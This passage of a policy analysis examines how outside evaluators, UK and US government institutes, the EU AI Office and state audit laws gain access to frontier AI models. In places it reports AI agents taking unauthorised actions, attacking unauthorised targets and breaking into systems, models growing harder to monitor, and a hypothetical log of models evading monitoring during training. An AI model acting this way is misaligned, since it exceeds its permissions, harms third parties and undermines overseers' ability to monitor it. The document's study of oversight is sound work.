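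There is a reasonable case for starting with narrow assessments. Apollo's four claims are specific enough to be proved wrong, and six people with four months may learn more about them by focusing on them than by reviewing the company broadly. OpenAI also called this a first phase, and its plan to broaden Transluce's access suggests the terms could improve. I think the agreements are worth having, but they do not yet fulfil the September pledge.

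### What holds the agreements together

The public descriptions of these agreements do not say on what grounds either side may end an agreement, how much notice it must give, or what remedy exists if a developer withholds records or insists on a redaction outside the agreed categories. METR can complain publicly about a redaction at Anthropic, but nothing public indicates that it could ask an arbitrator or a court to overrule the company. A developer might face only bad publicity for breaking its promise of access, even though an evaluator might be sued for breaching confidentiality.

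Both companies publicly named their evaluators, which puts some pressure on them to maintain access. If Anthropic took back METR's laptops and office space, people would probably notice and ask why. The silent exit in METR's pilot removed that pressure. OpenAI can end its short-term agreements more quietly by letting them expire and describing the work as complete. Its follow-on assessment with Transluce is only a stated intention.

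The source of an evaluator's money also affects how freely it can criticise. METR can afford to refuse payment for its assessments because, it says, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic pays Faculty directly and has discussed pilots in which nonprofits use their own funds. The quoted parts of OpenAI's announcement give no fees for Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire. A nonprofit without METR's donors may have to choose between taking a developer's money and turning down the work.

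Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, and Anthropic decides which tier each one enters. Donations can protect METR's budget if it publishes harsh findings, but they can't restore its access inside Anthropic if the company withdraws it.

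## Testing agreements with the British and American government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart are government bodies, but neither has the legal power to demand a model, so they test what developers agree to give them. A developer can lawfully refuse either institute, just as it can refuse METR.

The British and American institutes both began in 2023 as AI safety institutes. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The British institute, AISI, is larger. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its government backing at £360 million, while CAISI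 was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

### What the agreements provide

The American institute signed memorandums of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The agreements would give it access to each company's major new models before and after release, and it would work with the company to evaluate the models and reduce their risks, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. It would also work with the British institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Access after release is useful because developers keep changing their filters and outsiders often find new ways around them.

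On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent agency, NIST, developers frequently supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other parts of government can join the evaluation, in a classified environment if necessary, and the results are meant to prompt "voluntary product improvements". CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models.

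The announcement leaves out much of what an outsider would need to judge the agreements. It gives no minimum testing period or confidentiality terms, does not explain who decides what CAISI may publish, and mentions no penalty for refusing a test. According to the technology news site TNW, the agreements are voluntary commitments rather than contracts, and a company can withdraw at any time.

### From early reluctance to routine testing

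Developers were slow to give the British institute access to models before release. After Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, the government said in press releases that developers had promised this access, but the summit's statement on safety testing contained no specific commitments. By spring 2024, only one recent case was publicly known: Google DeepMind had given the institute limited use of a model. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

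Anthropic gave the British institute, AISI, access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model in June 2024. The British and American institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1, according to AISI's list of publications. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that by autumn 2025 the collaboration also covered the companies' safeguards and included deep access to their systems.

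Progress was uneven. In 2025, Google took 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro to publish a short safety document. A longer version mentioned outside testers but did not name them, so readers could not tell whether AISI was among them. But by spring 2026, according to Westminster Brief, a British minister had told Parliament that AISI was one of the few labs in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models.

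The Biden administration signed the first two American agreements, and the Trump administration kept them despite its hostility to AI regulation. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* found that CAISI's main work had stayed largely the same. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement even while it was in court with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk in March 2026. This is good evidence that the arrangement can survive political conflict, but weaker evidence of what a developer would do after an unwelcome finding, because the public doesn't know what CAISI found in most of its tests.

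### The American block on British access

AISI's access to American models depended on the American government as well as the developers. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

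Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

#### When it began and on what authority

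Nobody has published the date of the request. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official telling Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model", which suggests the policy began before September. Yet AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Both can be true if American officials had finished with Astra first, but no public account confirms this. The block was probably in place by 1 September, and certainly by the time Politico reported it.

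The reports describe a request and cite no legal power behind it. The US government had used such a power in June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Anthropic suspended access for every customer to avoid problems in complying. The September request had no comparable force, but a company that had received such an order three months earlier had good reason to avoid antagonizing the government.

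The request also resembles a plan in President Trump's executive order of 2 June. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the order called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". AISI could plausibly count as such a partner. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't tell whether officials based the request on it.

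#### Which evaluations it stopped

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that AISI is publicly known to have missed. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* raised the possibility that AISI also missed three models launched on 22 September, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic confirmed it.

| Model | Launch | Did AISI have access before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Yes |
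| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes, according to a British minister |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Not publicly known |

Even for Mythos 5.1, the link to the White House request is an inference. According to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico report, Anthropic said no organisation outside the United States had the model and that it was working with the American government to extend access to domestic and international partners. Anthropic did not say officials had told it to exclude AISI.

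Retaliation is another possible explanation, but it fits the facts less well. AISI had caught OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents taking unauthorised actions during its tests in August, but OpenAI still gave it access to Astra, and Anthropic also kept Mythos 5.1 from the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

#### How it ended

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. If the block began on 1 September, it lasted about six weeks.

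The British government has not published any written guarantee that access will continue. Asked how long it would last, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. His caution seems justified, because the block happened despite two earlier promises. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that the two governments agreed in 2024 to share access to models and pledged in September 2025 to advance the partnership between their institutes.

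### Why developers keep testing with governments

The institutes offer knowledge that developers can't easily get elsewhere. When the UK government set up its institute, it argued that only governments could run national-security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A developer can check whether its model gives advice about weapons, for instance, but may not know which details would help an attacker. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, gave a similar reason for working with CAISI. She said its technical and national-security expertise complements Microsoft's own testing, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

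Government contracts may give developers another reason to accept voluntary testing. After the June executive order, TechTarget warned that testing might become an unofficial requirement for companies that sell to federal agencies. There is little evidence for this. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic shows that the government will use its buying power against a developer, but that dispute was about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and Anthropic was already cooperating with CAISI.

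Developers also hope to avoid stricter rules. Several draft bills would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and make testing mandatory, though none had passed by May 2026. The day before CAISI announced its new agreements, news outlets reported that the administration was considering compulsory reviews. The order Trump signed a month later was much milder. It let companies decline without penalty, according to TNW, and its period was 30 days, down from the 90 reported for an earlier draft.

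Developers still face the threat of legislation. In October, a new White House task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. In June, a speaker in the House of Lords called for AI principles "on a statutory footing" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Developers can use their cooperation with the institutes as an argument against such laws, but only while they continue to cooperate.

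### What the institutes cannot do

CAISI cannot block or delay a release. If it tells a developer that a model is dangerous, the developer can still release it. Other parts of the government may be able to intervene, as the Commerce Department did with its export order in June, but that order restricted foreigners' access to models that were already released and did not give CAISI more time to test them.

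CAISI also has no subpoena power, so it cannot force a developer to hand over missing records. If it suspects that a developer has sent it an earlier version of a model than the one about to go on sale, it can ask for the training logs that would settle the question. If the developer refuses, CAISI can only qualify its conclusions or stop testing. AISI is in the same position as long as its access is voluntary.

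Publication is less clear-cut. AISI publishes a lot, including results developers may not like. In April, it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On 28 September, while the American block was apparently still in force, it reported that Astra attacked unauthorised targets in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

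However, nothing in the public descriptions of the agreements gives either institute the right to publish over a developer's objection. Governments also have reasons to withhold results that could help attackers, reveal classified knowledge or embarrass a minister. CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations therefore gives the public little idea of what the institute found or whether developers acted on the findings.

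### Bargaining as a government or as a nonprofit

A developer has more to lose by refusing CAISI than by refusing METR. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which can restrict exports, and the federal government also buys AI systems and proposes laws. METR can offer a developer useful criticism and a better reputation, and it can complain publicly if the developer treats it badly.

AISI's position is weaker than its budget suggests. Britain has no major frontier developer of its own, and the companies AISI tests answer first to the US government. Diplomacy may also make it harder for Britain to complain. When AISI missed out on testing Mythos 5.1, the British government did not criticise Anthropic but stressed that the two were still working closely together.

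Nonprofits have some advantages over both institutes. METR's access inside Anthropic includes internal systems and conversations with staff, whereas CAISI's announcement mentions only models. METR also chooses its own leaders, while the White House forced out CAISI's director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. A developer on good terms with the White House might then worry less about CAISI's findings, and one on bad terms might hesitate to share secrets with CAISI.

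### Should the institutes have compulsory powers?

The first argument for keeping testing voluntary is that developers may share more with an institute they trust. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute's "trusted relationships" enable it to test a range of major new models. A trusting developer may offer a version of its model without safeguards, let testers speak to the engineers who built it, or admit that an internal test went wrong. Under a legal duty, its lawyers might check every answer and hand over only what the law specifies.

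Voluntary testing can also be fast. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. A formal demand could lead to a dispute over its scope and then an appeal, and the model might be on sale before a court ruled. Agreements are also easier to change than rules, and rules written for this year's models may not fit next year's well.

These advantages are real, but compulsion would not necessarily destroy them. A law could require a basic level of access by a fixed deadline and leave developers free to offer more. It could also protect candid admissions from use in later penalties. Trust helps little when a developer has strong reasons to refuse access, which is when testing may be most needed. The *AI Next Steps Letter* (2026), sent in May, asked what policies would fill the gap if a company decided for "financial or political reasons" to stop sharing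 information or models with the American government. After the Mythos 5.1 episode, Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth".

A British testing law might not have helped in that episode, however. Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to anyone outside the United States, so a duty that applied to models offered in Britain might not have covered it. If Britain had demanded the model anyway, Washington could have turned its request into an export order, leaving Anthropic unable to obey both governments. Two researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead. Such a guarantee would need to be firmer than the promises of 2024 and 2025. For example, it could require each government to give notice and a written reason before restricting the other's access.

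Compulsory powers would do more in the United States, where most of these developers are based. They would also give whoever controls CAISI a way to pressure companies the president dislikes. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring the same tests of every developer above a set threshold and by protecting the institute's director from dismissal without cause.

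## The European Commission's powers under the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to order a developer to answer questions or open a model to inspection, and to fine a developer that refuses. The British and American institutes lack these powers. The Commission is the European Union's executive, and its AI Office does this work under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

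Until then, the Commission depended on developers to grant access voluntarily. By May it had met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview, and its spokesman still couldn't say whether it would get access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model unprompted. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos in June, after the EU had sought it for months, The Next Web reported.

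### From talks to fines

In a public answer on *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls technical meetings with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers when the meetings are not enough. The Act also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" before each formal step.

The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply on a developer's behalf, but the developer remains responsible for anything they leave out.

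Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do so if the answers to its questions were insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. In urgent cases involving systemic risk, it doesn't have to send questions first.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Alarming documents from the developer are not enough, so the Commission must evaluate the model before it can use this power. The article also lets the Commission restrict a model's sale, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. If, during a structured dialogue, the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close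 the matter.

Fines come under Article 101, which covers four failures:

- breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models;
- not complying with a request for information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- not carrying out a measure required under Article 93;
- not giving the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine for each of the four is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for withholding information or access, but that figure comes from a different article of the Act, on misleading national authorities, and doesn't apply here.

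The Commission only has to show negligence, so a company could be fined for carelessly forgetting to search one of its servers. The maximum fine is based on turnover in the preceding financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's revenue tripled in a year, it would risk at most 1% of its current revenue.

### What an evaluation could open up

The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, also covers model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators tried.

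On paper, this goes further than any access evaluators have negotiated. METR has roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and OpenAI gives its evaluators selected resources for agreed questions. The Commission, by contrast, decides what an evaluation needs and can punish a refusal. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions interviews with staff, though Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that regulators can interview employees during investigations.

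The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, either after a public call or directly from its scientific panel of outside advisers. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with frontier developers, so the Commission would have to examine the independence of the evaluators who know these companies best. If it judged independence strictly, it might have to rely on academics who have never worked inside a frontier developer.

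A developer can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the developer clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the regulation gives them no right to publish. An expert working for the Commission could therefore tell the public less than METR does about Anthropic, even if the expert sees more.

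### The Code of Practice on external evaluators

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate those models, but not to involve outsiders. That requirement appears in the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It can skip this for a given risk if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip this if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds no qualified evaluators. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

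A developer that would rather avoid outside evaluators could use either exception to do so. The signatory makes the first comparison between the old model and the new one, and it might take an outside test to show that the comparison was wrong. A signatory could also attract few applicants by offering too little time or money. An Article 91 request is a good way for the AI Office to ask for the signatory's reasoning and the text of the call for applicants.

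The Code calls for evaluators to receive adequate access. It lists examples to provide "as appropriate", including a model's activations, its chains of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards, but none of these is an absolute minimum. It also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A developer can cite security as a reason to give less access, or argue that a particular test needs less time.

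After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, with a similar exception for models no riskier than earlier ones. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for publishing findings, provided the evaluators follow rules such as responsible disclosure. Many negotiated agreements offer evaluators less protection.

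Meta is the most prominent Western developer that did not sign, as Euronews (2026) noted when enforcement began. It must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. Christoph reports that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told non-signatories to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

It is unclear whether a non-signatory must use outside evaluators. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November that the Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test the models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Meta could reply that Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation and that its own staff can do it. The Commission could answer that outside testing is now part of the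 state of the art. The Commission's reading seems better, but no court has ruled on it.

### The first requests

The Commission sent its first requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but the press had already reported them on 26 August.

A Commission spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which draws on an interview with Virkkunen, reports that the questions to more than 30 companies concerned copyright, and that a separate batch on safety and security went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said that the Commission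 had not sent requests to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some.

The safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, how they act on outside safety recommendations, and how much access they give external evaluators. The answers could let the Commission compare access agreements that developers and evaluators keep confidential, and see whether one company refuses what another readily provides. The same comparison would help evaluators negotiate, but the Commission has not published the answers.

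It has not published the requests, their deadlines or the names of the first recipients either. Virkkunen said in a speech in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. According to that report, both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

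Nobody has reported a company refusing to answer the Commission. On 9 November, Virkkunen said that all the companies had answered and that her staff were analysing the replies, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Three days earlier, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' break-ins. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

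By late November, the Commission had announced no Article 92 evaluation and no fine under the Act. In an open letter backed by researchers including Stuart Russell, three civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Three months is not long for a European investigation, so it is too early to judge the Commission's resolve by the lack of penalties.

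#### The exemption for research

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the break-ins. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for such work. The unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack may be such a model.

The Commission could reasonably reply that its guidelines treat the duty to manage systemic risk as covering a model's whole life cycle, starting with its main training run. A test can also reveal weaknesses in security or monitoring that affect the company's released models. But if a court accepted the exemption for models that a company uses only internally, the Commission could lose its power to demand information about the models outsiders know least about. OpenAI and Anthropic have not publicly refused to answer on this ground.

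### Detecting an incomplete answer

In May 2017, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it about the purchase of WhatsApp. When Facebook sought approval for the purchase in 2014, it told the Commission that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. It repeated this in reply to a request for information, and the Commission approved the purchase. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. The Commission found that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this.

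The case shows that the Commission will punish a misleading answer even when the answer didn't decide the outcome. It is less reassuring about detection, because the Commission reopened the question after Facebook's subsidiary announced a new feature, and a developer that hides a bad test result may never have to announce anything similar. It is also less reassuring about deterrence, because the fine was well under 1% of the $19 billion that Facebook had agreed to pay for WhatsApp, and the approval stood. Merger law capped the fine at 1% of turnover for each infringement. The AI Act's cap is three times as high, but in the earlier worked example even the largest fine would deter concealment only if the chance of detection exceeded one third.

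The AI Office has few people for this work. It employed more than 140 people in spring 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a reply by Virkkunen reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It had added 38 more by the end of July. Christoph cites a study by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Checking answers takes a lot of labour, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident found.

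The Commission also needs somewhere to run models securely. *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026) reports that the Commission was still building its own test environments in September, so it probably wasn't ready to evaluate a frontier model on its own equipment. It could use the developer's systems instead, but would then have to trust them more.

Some incomplete answers will be easier to catch because developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which can compare those reports with their answers and with what others find. The Commission can check, for instance, whether OpenAI's list of incidents in Europe includes the agents' posts on the abandoned German website. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes seem not to know what their agents are doing. A company in that position could give an incomplete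 answer without lying.

A test result that exists only on a developer's servers is much harder to find, and the best chance of finding it may be through an employee who knows about it. *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an anonymous reporting tool that lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions without learning who the employee is. But the Commission keeps its requests to developers secret, so an engineer who could recognise a false answer may never learn that it asked the question. Publishing the questions without the answers would help and would expose few trade secrets.

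### Confidentiality and the right not to confess

Developers can't refuse a request merely because the answer contains trade secrets, but Article 78 requires the Commission, and anyone working for it, to keep such material confidential. They may ask only for strictly necessary data, must protect it against cyberattack, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The July regulation extends these last duties to outside experts.

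This makes disclosure safer for developers but keeps the answers from other evaluators, and deletion could make an evaluation hard to repeat. But once the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can make a company justify each confidentiality claim and describe what it has redacted. It can also overrule a claim if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, whereas METR can only complain about a redaction at Anthropic.

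EU law also limits what the Commission can make a company say about itself. The leading case is *Orkem* (1989), in which a French chemicals company challenged questions about a suspected cartel. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand facts and existing documents, even if they helped to prove an offence. But it could not force the company to give answers that amounted to admitting one, because proving the offence was the Commission's job. The ruling concerned competition law but rests on general rights of defence, so it probably applies to the AI Act too.

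Under *Orkem*, the Commission could ask OpenAI when its staff first noticed suspicious network traffic, what they did next and what they wrote about it. It probably couldn't make OpenAI answer "Why did you fail to assess this risk properly?" This limit has little practical effect when the Commission can draw its own conclusions from the records. It matters more when a company has few records, because the Commission's clearest power is to compel documents.

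### Developers outside Europe

The Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative in Europe whom the Commission can contact, but the representative may not have the money to pay a large fine. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and customers in Europe, so the Commission has leverage over them. A foreign company that releases its weights for free may have no offices or customers there. The Commission could order it to withdraw the model, but people would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

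Even a company with a European office can resist. The law firm Sorainen reports a preliminary finding by the Commission that the Chinese-founded shopping site Temu failed to comply with several requests for information under a separate law on foreign subsidies. The Commission also objected to how Temu cooperated with an unannounced inspection in Ireland. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act do not mention unannounced inspections, so an AI developer would have more control over what the Commission sees first.

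A developer can also keep a model out of Europe, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1. The developer would lose sales, but the Commission would have a much weaker legal claim to examine the model. The Commission's power over older models is limited for now, because those on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Political pressure could weaken enforcement without any change in the law. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July under its competition rules for digital markets, and a large fine on OpenAI could prompt another threat. The Commission's legal powers look fairly secure, because the EU left them unchanged when it postponed other parts of the AI Act this year, and abolishing them would take new legislation. The Commission can also wait, since it has five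 years to fine a developer for a misleading answer. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

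## Audits required by American law

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. This mixes compelled disclosure with negotiated access, because the law requires the audit but the developer chooses the auditor, pays for the work and settles the details in a contract. The European Commission, by contrast, can choose its own evaluators.

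Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 into law on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the third state to regulate frontier developers' safety practices, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The audit duty applies only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a start-up that spent billions on training but had $400 million in revenue wouldn't need an audit.

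Each covered developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The framework must explain how the developer sets its risk thresholds, secures its models, responds to serious incidents and handles models that only its own staff use. The developer must follow the framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use.

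The auditor checks whether the developer has done all this, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good. If a developer promises not to release a model that can do a certain dangerous task, the auditor can find that the developer broke the promise, but not that it should have chosen an easier task as the warning sign. A developer can therefore make an audit easier to pass by promising less, though it must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to its framework.

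The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff real authority to carry out the framework. This requirement is valuable because OpenAI's embedded assessments do not cover whether senior staff have that authority.

#### What the auditor sees and who reads the report

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The Act doesn't mention staff interviews or use of the models, so an auditor who wants either should get it written into the contract.

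The auditor's report goes to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version. Legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some unredacted copies, because another clause exempts those copies from public-records requests.

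The developer can redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed text for five years. The Act doesn't specify who settles disputes over redactions.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of that revenue, compared with the European Union's ceiling of 3%. The law therefore relies mainly on the embarrassment of a bad published report.

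### California and New York

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one template, with very similar definitions and thresholds. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer can comply by disclosing that none did. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent of the Illinois audit in either state as of July.

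California then passed SB 813, which became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes it as a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models and their safeguards. In the version that a California State Assembly committee analysed before passage, the state would designate auditors with proven expertise, who could check a model against state law or an advanced safety standard. The 2025 version of another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state.

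| Law or bill | Who has duties | Outside evaluation | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | Annual audit from 2028 | The developer |
| California SB 53 | Large developers | Optional, but the developer discloses how far it used outsiders | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | Optional, with similar disclosure | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Mainly auditors and the state | Audits against state law or an advanced safety standard | The state designates qualified auditors |
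| California AB 1405 (2025 version) | Auditors | Auditors enrol with the state first | Whoever commissions the audit |

SB 813 appears to increase the supply of auditors without requiring developers to hire them. The Illinois law requires audits but does not certify auditors. A developer could reasonably use a California-designated auditor for its Illinois audit.

The California and New York laws also differ in their penalties and protections for employees. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, while the RAISE Act has the same $1 million and $3 million limits as the Illinois law. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks and lets them sue if the developer retaliates. The RAISE Act has no comparable section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general labour law.

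### If a developer refuses to show its incident logs

A hypothetical example shows what each party could do under the Illinois law. In its framework, a developer promises that staff will log every time a model evades monitoring during training, and will review the log before any release. In March 2028, the auditor asks for the log. The developer refuses because the entries would reveal how it trains its models.

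The auditor has the better legal argument. Without the log, the auditor can't tell whether staff kept the promise, so the log is reasonably necessary. The Act also protects trade secrets by restricting how the auditor reads a document, for instance in a locked room without a notebook. Those restrictions would be pointless if a developer could withhold whatever was secret.

But the Act doesn't give the auditor subpoena power or a right to sue. The auditor can describe the refusal in its report, which must cover material departures from the Act's audit rules and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. The auditor can also decline to certify that the developer complied.

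The auditor can also resign. The developer could then hire a more accommodating firm, and the Act doesn't require anyone to tell the state about the change. A broad enough confidentiality clause in the contract might prevent the first auditor from explaining why it left. This resembles the silent exit in METR's pilot, except that the developer still needs a signed audit from someone. A careful auditor would insist on a clause allowing it to tell the attorney general about any refusal of access.

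#### The attorney general and the public

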